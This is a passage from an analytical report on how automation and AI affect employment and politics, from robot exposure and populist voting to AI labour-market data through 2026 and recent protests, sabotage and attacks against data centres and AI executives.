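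Other researchers have found similar patterns in Italian municipalities, in Sweden and across several countries. Several of the studies use the same robot counts, so their results are not fully independent. Piero Stanig, who co-wrote the European study, told PsyPost that it documents one of the many processes behind the political change.

These results also do not show that automation increased the radical right's total vote, because comparing districts within an election shows where support was higher but misses any effect shared by the whole country. New technology also benefits many workers. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers over time and linked them to their industries' investment in computing. Workers whose wages rose because of this investment became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when the Conservatives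 were in power. In Germany, regions with more robots lost factory jobs but gained even more service and professional jobs, and people in those jobs tend to favour newer left-wing parties. For these reasons, Gallego and Kurer expect a smaller electoral backlash than is commonly assumed.

### Lost income, fear and social standing

Lost income is the simplest explanation for the link between robots and voting, but it does not fit all the evidence. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to say their household income was too low. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. But if hardship itself moved votes, the poorest people should have reacted most strongly. In *The "Losers of Automation"* (2019), Im and colleagues found that the risk of automation increased radical-right support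 among people who were "coping on present income". Gallego and Kurer note that this effect did not appear among those already struggling.

A second explanation is fear of losing income. Thomas Kurer followed workers in Germany, Britain and Switzerland over time and found that those who still worked in routine jobs were the most likely to support right-wing populists. Routine jobs consist mainly of tasks with fixed procedures, which machines can take over relatively easily.

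Rough arithmetic from the American study also suggests that most of the voters who moved towards Trump had not lost a job to a robot. Exposure in the average county rose by 0.82 robots per thousand workers. At six jobs per robot, that would be about 5 lost jobs per thousand workers, while the study's preferred estimate implies an extra 11 votes per thousand for Trump. Even if all the displaced workers had switched, they could have supplied only about half of those votes. Some of the other voters may have been relatives of displaced workers, or people who feared losing their own jobs.

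The third explanation is lost social standing. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that less educated men felt their status had fallen relative to other people's between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who placed themselves lower in society were more likely to support the radical right. A worker can lose standing without losing pay. A skilled machinist may earn the same after a robot is installed but now spend the day watching it.

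If lost standing were the main cause, money alone would not undo the political effects. There is some evidence for this. Jane Gingrich found that workers in routine jobs were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with more generous early retirement, more spending on services or stronger job protection. Gallego and Kurer call this the only careful comparative study of the question. Countries with generous welfare states also differ in many other ways. The result is consistent with the finding that budget cuts increase protest, since support might prevent unrest without reducing the populist vote.

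*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, and one in five said they would stay in it even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120 per cent of their salary. The theory fits less well with the finding that workers who cared most about status were willing to leave for the least money, apparently because many planned to start a business or find other work. The survey asked hypothetical questions about leaving voluntarily, which may be quite different from losing a job to a machine.

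Fear and loss of status are hard to separate because a worker who expects to lose a job may expect to lose both income and respect. Anelli and colleagues still found an effect after accounting for status threat, so status threat probably isn't the whole explanation.

Workers outside factories could have similar motives. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that, in 26 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI were also more likely to support the radical right. The surveys were conducted before ChatGPT's release, when AI had displaced few people, so the link may reflect fear of displacement or features of those jobs other than their exposure to AI.

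### Blaming immigrants and trade

In their 2019 paper, Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots reduced support for pro-trade left-wing parties and had no clear effect on support for protectionist left-wing parties, even though people who lose income might be expected to support parties that promise to redistribute it. In the later version, exposure increased support for the radical left, but only a third as much as for the radical right, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*. Stanig suspects that the left didn't benefit more partly because labour unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, have declined. Another possible reason is that workers blame immigrants and foreign competitors for the damage done by machines.

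Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, tested this idea with a national survey from the 2016 American election. Wu used respondents' descriptions of their work to estimate how easily computers could do each job. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu allowed for education, income, party, nationalism and ethnic prejudice. The odds of a more restrictive answer on immigration were almost 60 per cent higher for workers at the highest risk than for those at no risk. The pattern held among workers in jobs that nobody could do from abroad, which makes it harder to explain as a response to foreign competition. Risk had no clear link with attitudes to offshoring, which most respondents opposed whatever their job.

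The survey shows that people at risk from automation hold these views, but it does not show that automation caused those views or that respondents had misunderstood their situation. Two experiments provide more direct evidence. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people wanted more protection from imports after hearing about job losses, even when the losses were due to technology or falling demand. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz asked participants to choose which workers to lay off, and participants chose more immigrants when told that the reason was automation than when told it was a general restructuring.

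Politicians also have reasons to talk about trade rather than automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that nationalist voters agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, so a candidate who attacks imports divides fewer supporters. A tariff or a border wall is easier to explain than a policy on robots, and it lets politicians blame foreigners. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, and Wu found only six references to automation on Clinton's campaign website.

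Even so, many people see automation as a threat when asked about it. In a 2014 survey of Americans without work, 35 per cent said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they were out of work, slightly more than the 32 per cent who mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines. But in the survey that Wu used, only 3 of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. The difference suggests that opposition to automation was widespread but had not become a political issue. It might have become one if a leading politician had campaigned on it.

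What people blame for job losses influences which policies they want. In Chaudoin and Mangini's American experiment, job losses from domestic automation made people favour redistribution over regulation, while losses from globalisation made them favour restrictions. *Automation versus openness (2023)*, a study from Spain, found no such difference, with the threat of automation producing no more demand for redistribution than the threat of foreign competition. Kuo and colleagues (2021) found that workers who worried about displacement wanted governments to slow technological change. Automation can produce demands for tariffs, welfare or limits on the technology, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will dominate.

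### Telling people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether workers blame the wrong cause for job losses because they lack information. Participants who learned how many jobs automation could destroy did not become less opposed to immigration and trade, or more supportive of retraining and other policies to prepare workers. Zhang told Axios (*Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019) that right-wing populism "is not only an economic story" and that support for Trump might come from people who felt threatened by outsiders.

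The results count against the idea that blaming immigrants is a simple mistake of fact. They are weaker evidence against the voting studies, because reading about job losses is very different from living through them. A worker whose town has lost its factory has had years to form an opinion, and a paragraph in a survey is unlikely to change it. The voting studies also measured votes, which robots could shift towards a candidate even if learning about robots did not change anyone's views on policy.

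An average effect of zero can also result from opposite changes that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information made them less worried, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their earlier beliefs, and some people moved in opposite directions.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) extended this work to AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about the effects on jobs was widespread.

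### Job loss and turnout

Displaced workers may also stop voting. Kurer found that routine workers who became unemployed tended to abstain, while those who kept their threatened jobs turned to right-wing populists. The abstention resembles the resignation in Marienthal and is another reason to doubt that the people hurt most by automation will react most strongly. An electoral backlash may come mostly from people whose jobs are threatened but not yet lost.

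People without secure work may abstain because they come to feel they have no influence. González-Rostani argues that the economic uncertainty created by automation can have this effect. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots had less confidence in their ability to take part in politics. But Gallego and Kurer point out that few researchers have examined when technological change leads to abstention and when it leads to populist voting.

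Abstention also complicates the American results, because a party's share of the vote can rise without anyone changing sides. Suppose 50 people in a county vote Republican and 50 vote Democratic. If 10 of the Democrats lose their jobs and stay at home at the next election, the Republican share rises from 50 per cent to almost 56 per cent with the same 50 votes. Frey and colleagues measured each county's vote shares, so they could not distinguish voters who had switched to Trump from Democrats who had stopped voting.

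## AI and jobs up to December 2026, and what the public thinks

By December 2026 AI had displaced far fewer workers than some of its developers had predicted. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In November 2026 economists at the bank Goldman Sachs wrote that the American layoff rate had stayed historically low, despite fears at the start of the year of a wave of AI layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 per cent of their employees. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series.

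### Layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, equal to 0.3 per cent of the layoffs American employers made in September.

The count could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out companies that cut staff without mentioning AI, and those that shrink by not replacing people who leave. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes an interview in which Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, called AI a "convenient boogey-man" for such cuts. Some companies may also be dismissing people to pay for AI, whether or not it can do their work.

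Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Such a sharp fall would be unlikely if AI were steadily replacing workers, so the figures probably depend a good deal on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain their cuts.

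A survey of workers suggests a much larger number. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers on behalf of the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI", and gave the automation of their tasks as an example. About 3 per cent said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The margin of error for a sample of that size is about one percentage point. Three per cent of the roughly 160 million people on American payrolls would be almost 5 million, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Neither number is a good measure of displacement, because Goldman's method misses most small employers and freelancers, and workers may not know why they lost a job. In the same survey, 9 per cent said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of AI, and 6 per cent said they had found a type of job that did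 not exist before AI.

AI has led to fewer job cuts than employers expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which 32 per cent of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14 per cent said it had. Adoption is still at an early stage, with only a quarter of American workplaces using AI.

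AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the general trend in construction since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few are likely to go to people who have lost office jobs.

### Jobs that employers never filled

The largest estimate of AI's possible effect on employment comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the labour research group Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US. It found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would have predicted. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

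The calculation extends the trend from 2005 to 2019, which would have led to about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by late 2026, and subtracts the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for just under half of the gap, and the rest is jobs that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued.

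No one knows how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing also suggests other causes, because the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. RAISE US also has some stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it with more than $500 million to help workers change careers, and that its partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic.

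Researchers have looked for clearer evidence among people in their early twenties, who do much of the routine work that AI can take over. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

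The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. A Chinese article on the new version, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), reports that on a simpler measure the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, mainly because firms hired less. The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of the gap. Part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, it shrinks once they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

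Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in the government's main household survey. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in the four previous summers, because unemployment in this group always rises after graduation. Unemployment did not rise significantly more than usual in 2026, and it did not rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

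The two studies may both be right because they measure different things. Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have become programmers become shop managers instead, the exposed occupations have 90 workers and the others 110, a gap of 18 per cent, even though nobody is unemployed. The ten may still earn less than they had hoped, but neither the gap nor the unemployment rate measures that.

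AI could also be lowering pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, measured AI use from records of what people ask Anthropic's models to do. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in those with high AI use, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was steepest among the lowest-paid workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment fell and pay hardly changed. The Apollo study compares whole occupations, so it could miss job losses confined to the youngest workers in them.

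Call-centre work is the clearest case of a declining occupation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such falls since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in line with other office work, but it stalled or shrank after ChatGPT's release while other office work kept growing, whereas a general slump would have affected both. Half of the workers who leave take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and only about one in nine moves into a growing, better-paid field such as software. However, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry,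 which includes many call centres and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing.

### Who is likelier to protest

The number of missing white-collar jobs is about seven times the number of layoffs attributed to AI. If AI accounts for even a third of those missing jobs, most of the people it has harmed so far failed to get a job rather than lost one. They are probably harder to organise than people who were laid off.

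Dismissed workers know who dismissed them and when, and they know one another. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a better candidate. People who have never had a job cannot strike. In the United States they usually cannot claim unemployment benefit, because it depends on past earnings, so the record low in benefit claims is weak evidence about them. AT&T and German carmakers both cut their workforces partly by hiring fewer people, and neither faced violence.

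The Swing riots are a counterexample, since farmers did not have to dismiss labourers either and could just stop offering them threshing work. But those labourers lived in the same villages, had done this work every winter and could see the machine that had replaced them. Today's graduates share little of this once they leave university, although they do share the disappointed expectations that Gurr thought dangerous. If companies began dismissing experienced staff in large numbers, protest would become easier to organise.

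### What people expect and want

Far more people worry about AI than say they have lost a job to it. In a February 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 19 per cent expected it to improve the economy (Garekar 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). Some of the other respondents will have expected a mixed effect or none, rather than harm.

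Young people seem more worried than others. In an October 2026 report by the retirement company TIAA, 40 per cent of those surveyed said AI in the workplace threatened their retirement plans, compared with 51 per cent of Generation Z. If fear affects how people vote more than job loss does, as Kurer's study of routine workers suggested, a political reaction could come well before mass displacement.

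Opinion on AI does not yet divide along party lines. In the Annenberg survey, nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the university, thinks either party could benefit by persuading voters that it has the right approach. But people can favour regulation without making it a priority when they vote, as happened with automation in 2016. The Annenberg answers do not show whether people care about AI more than prices or immigration.

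Some of the anger at work has little to do with losing jobs. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, argues that AI has mostly made workers miserable instead of replacing them, and cites a report from the jobs site Glassdoor showing growing hostility to managers who push AI on their staff. Union demands cover both concerns. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and a ban on automated decisions about hiring, firing and discipline. The journalists' union objected to shoddy work, as the Nottinghamshire knitters had, but unlike them it could appeal to an arbitrator. It won a case that forced the owner of *Politico* to shut down two AI tools in May 2026 because they were publishing reports full of errors without editorial review.

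In surveys about what governments should do, the political scientist Beatrice Magistro and colleagues found support for retraining, but also for barriers to trade and immigration, which would not stop employers from replacing staff with software. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments, using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. If the economists' account of rioting is right, these jobs should also do more than cash payments to prevent unrest.

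Jacobs's survey suggests that cash and jobs would satisfy different people. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, the most in favour of redistribution and the most willing to dismantle existing political institutions. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics increased most in those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status. These workers also became more likely to see the political system as "rigged". Jacobs concludes that a guaranteed income may be necessary in a severe AI shock but would probably not be enough.

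These answers do not establish that fear of AI reduces trust in democracy, because people who already distrust politicians may also be quicker to believe that AI will ruin their industry. To test whether the fear itself reduces trust, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about AI as either a replacement for workers or a tool for them, then compare the two groups' trust in democracy.

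### Present conditions and the historical predictors

The table compares the United States in late 2026 with the earlier cases that turned violent, using the same seven conditions as before. The last column is a judgement.

| Condition | Violent cases | United States, late 2026 | Similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | From a few years to several decades | Gradual so far | Yes, but speed predicted little |
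| Concentration | Usually one district, region or city | Spread across the country, though concentrated among the young | Mostly not |
| Other work | Usually scarce | Few layoffs, but slow hiring | Partly |
| Income support | Little, or under strain | Benefits for dismissed workers, seldom for new entrants | Partly |
| Organisation | Often strong locally | Unions represent few of the office workers at risk | Mostly not |
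| Legal channels | Few, or already exhausted | Votes, courts and collective bargaining | No |
| Simultaneous shocks | Present in every case | No recession | Not yet |

Finding other work is harder than the low layoff rate suggests. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, equal to only 3.4 per cent of the number on their payrolls. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job and that those aged 35 and over are suffering most. Slow hiring harms people at the start of their careers, while layoffs would do more harm to people with families and mortgages.

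*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, partly because roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. The report also forecasts that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces. Those new jobs may be little help to an office clerk who would need several years of training to become a nurse.

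A recession could change several rows of the table at once. In an analysis by Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 14 million people at today's level of employment.

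If AI follows that pattern, many workers will lose their jobs just as other work becomes scarce and governments run short of money. Most of the violent cases occurred under similar conditions, except that Americans would still be able to vote, sue and bargain. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027, but the economy has weakened. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

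Displacement may also remain gradual. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects people to spend more of their time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of a task. Gradual displacement would give most workers time to retrain or retire.

Two of the historical predictors are still hard to measure. National figures by age and occupation may not show local concentration, such as a town where one large employer has automated most of its office work. Employment figures also do not measure relative deprivation, which could be greatest among graduates who have found work but not in the profession they trained for.

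## Protest, attacks and elections over AI in 2025 and 2026

People began attacking targets connected with AI before AI had displaced many workers. On 6 April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Four days later a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. European anarchists had also sabotaged building sites and power supplies, citing AI as one of their reasons. No evidence has emerged that any of these people had lost a job to a machine, and most of the reasons they gave were unrelated to employment.

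### The April attacks in the United States

Shortly after midnight, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's City-County Council, and left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The gunfire woke Gibson, but neither he nor his eight-year-old son was hurt. Good Morning America reported that a city commission had approved a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood on 1 April. Gibson had spoken in favour of the project, saying it would create about 300 jobs, and he continued to support it after the shooting. Opposition to data centres in the county was widespread but had never turned violent before, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

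Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had arrested nobody by the next day, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, ACLED, which records protests and political violence, still listed the attacker as unidentified in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). The note is therefore the only direct evidence of a motive, and it gives no reason for opposing data centres. Local residents had protested about the effects on the environment and the neighbourhood, and the attacker may have shared those concerns or been angry about AI more generally.

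More is known about the attack on Altman's home, though no court had ruled on the allegations by July. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman and throwing a firebomb at the house on 10 April. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says police found him carrying a document entitled "Your Last Warning". It allegedly called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

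Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson and carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward has since said that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for a programme that offers treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking a place in it for now. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

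Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama are about human extinction, not unemployment. One online post included the warning that "the Intelligence race is likely to lead to human extinction". He had a part-time job at a pizzeria and was attending community college. Ward says Moreno-Gama had publicly campaigned for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. If both the prosecution's allegations and the defence's account of his illness are correct, his beliefs may explain why he targeted Altman, and the illness may help explain why he turned to violence when almost everyone with similar beliefs did not.

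Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligent discharge over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property. Negligent discharge suggests carelessness with a gun, so the incident should not be counted as a second attack over AI without further evidence.

Federal prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim set fire that month to the warehouse in Ontario, California, where he worked, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. He allegedly complained about low pay in messages to a colleague. Of the month's violent incidents, this was the most like an attack by an angry workforce, but it did not concern AI. Although warehouses are automating heavily, Abdulkarim is not reported to have mentioned automation.

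### Sabotage in Europe

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) treats the American attacks and several European ones as anti-technology extremism. Such extremists see modern technology as a single system that threatens humanity and the planet, and believe that violence against it is urgent. They attack infrastructure that keeps the system running. They also attack people who represent it, hoping to inspire others. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

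The table lists the European attacks in Lubrano's timeline. Anarchist groups claimed responsibility for all four.

| Date | Place | Target | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Building site for an AI data centre | Surveillance, and weapons used in Gaza |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Power cables | Fossil fuels, and the electricity that AI data centres use |
| April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Building site for a university technology centre | Links between technology, research and war |
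| April 2026 | Near Bourges, France | Electrical facilities supplying arms factories | Links between technology, research and war |

The Berlin attack harmed the public most, cutting off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. Lubrano mentions no arrests for any of the four. On 3 April, police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1996. The man allegedly wanted a return to life before industry and ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

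Lubrano does not report lost jobs as a reason for any of these cases. Some of the groups also predate the current AI boom. The Vulkangruppe, the network that claimed the Berlin attack, has existed since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks on railways, power lines and other infrastructure. In 2024 it halted production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days. At least in Europe, the attacks on AI may come more from existing militants choosing a new target than from new militants.

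Lubrano thinks separate groups and individuals are converging on similar targets without a coordinated campaign, and he expects the violence to escalate. The evidence for an upward trend is weak. Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has compiled a full database of anti-technology attacks, so it is hard to tell whether they have become more frequent or only attracted more attention. He also cites figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, on left-wing and anarchist attacks, which made up 46 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. Most of the left-wing and anarchist attacks damaged property and hurt nobody. The figures combine anti-technology attacks with many others, and a share can rise because other kinds of terrorism have declined.

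### Anger without an obvious culprit

Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has proposed a broader explanation of how AI might give people reasons to become violent, whereas most research on AI and terrorism is about how violent people could use AI. He divides these reasons into economic, political and personal grievances. Economic grievances include lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burdens of living near a data centre. Political grievances include surveillance, AI in warfare and governments' failure to control the technology. Personal grievances include isolation and the harm that chatbots have allegedly done to vulnerable people. He counts fear of extinction as political because those who hold it believe governments will not act in time.

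He argues that AI often does harm without anyone clearly being responsible, which he calls an "accountability gap". For example, a program may refuse someone's benefits claim because of choices made months earlier by designers who knew nothing about that person. No individual decided to refuse the claim. The claimant may then direct their anger at a visible symbol of the technology, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building.

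The anger may grow if, as he also argues, AI changes people's lives faster than institutions can respond. As prominent executives hire guards, attackers may target people with less protection, including researchers and local officials who approve data centres.

The two main American cases are poor examples of the accountability gap, though the idea is plausible. Gibson had publicly supported a particular building, so his responsibility for it was fairly clear, and OpenAI's chief executive is an obvious person to blame for what OpenAI builds. The order of the attacks doesn't suggest a shift to softer targets either, since the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on the better-known executive. Researchers could test for such a shift by checking whether threats against local officials increased after AI companies improved their security, and comparing them with threats against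 officials who had no connection with AI.

Veilleux-Lepage also thinks the gap distinguishes AI from earlier technologies. But there are partial precedents, such as the Silesian weavers who attacked local merchants in 1844, although many of the machines ruining them were abroad. Attacks on substitute targets therefore predate AI, though AI could make them more common.

He acknowledges that the argument is an untested theory based on historical comparisons and a few recent cases, mostly from North America, Britain and western Europe. He does not claim to predict when violence will occur, and he accepts that very few people with these grievances turn to violence. He warns that treating ordinary critics of AI as extremists could convince more of them that lawful opposition is useless.

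People can attack a technology over a harm that isn't real. In 2020 people destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain, many because they believed a false theory that 5G signals spread COVID-19. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to eliminate most jobs could lead to violence even if employment did not fall.

Public approval might also encourage imitators. Moreno-Gama had allegedly called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, after Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. An Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing found that 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 29 considered it at least somewhat acceptable. Calling a killing acceptable in a poll is very different from being willing to kill, and the victim ran a health insurer, so the result is weak evidence of attitudes to violence over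 AI.

### Counting protests and threats

ACLED counted close to 75 American demonstrations against data centres in the first four months of 2026. More than 40 per cent of them, or at least 30, took place in April, roughly as many as the demonstrations against President Trump that month. Demonstrations of all kinds had fallen by 76 per cent since March, so this comparison makes the movement look larger than it was. Protests against data centres made up only about 4 per cent of the 789 demonstrations in ACLED's latest monthly count.

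These figures count events rather than people, so a dozen neighbours outside a planning meeting count the same as a march of thousands. Four months is also too short to establish a lasting trend, and data-centre protests may rise simply because developers have announced more projects.

The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, looked for threats on social media, mainly X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. Its report, *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), describes a large increase in posts about data centres from April 2026. The organisation found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, but these were a small fraction of the opposition it recorded. Most direct threats of violence targeted infrastructure, and a minority targeted officials or companies.

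A count of hundreds of posts cannot be used to estimate the number of likely attackers, because it includes harassment and jokes as well as explicit threats, and one person can post many times. A keyword search will also miss some posts that use misspellings, memes and emojis to avoid moderation. The increase after April came partly from news stories that users shared repeatedly, such as claims that building work for a Meta data centre had polluted drinking water in Georgia.

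The posts were mostly about electricity and water. Worries about jobs appeared among broader complaints about AI, but The Soufan Center had searched for discussion of data centres, which would produce more posts about power bills than about redundancies. A search for posts about AI at work might produce very different results.

In May the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where developers were building a contested data centre, announced her resignation, citing death threats. In June the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior officials at a sporting event at the White House. The Soufan Center says data centres' water use was one of several grievances behind the plot. In July members of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion attacked a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, citing its electricity use and the power of a few very rich people.

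### Lawful opposition to data centres

Most opponents used lawful methods, and they often succeeded. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in American data centre projects that were blocked or delayed between March and June 2025, though the delayed projects may still go ahead. By spring 2026, more than 4,000 data centres were operating in the United States, and about 3,000 more were planned or under construction. About 42 per cent of Americans lived within five miles of an existing or planned data centre, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by ACLED.

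After the council in Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000 people, approved a data centre, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election. Residents of Monterey Park in California voted to ban data centres permanently. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it in April. New York then became the first state to adopt such a ban, though only for the largest facilities. The state said the ban was meant to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment.

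Similar restrictions exist abroad. Amsterdam has banned new or expanded data centres until at least 2030, and Germany allows new ones above 70 megawatts in only two places because its power grid is congested.

In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Opposition came from both Republican and Democratic areas, and it may be easier to sustain because people can oppose a data centre without agreeing about AI. One resident may object to the noise, another to higher bills and a third to the technology itself, and all three can vote against the same planning application.

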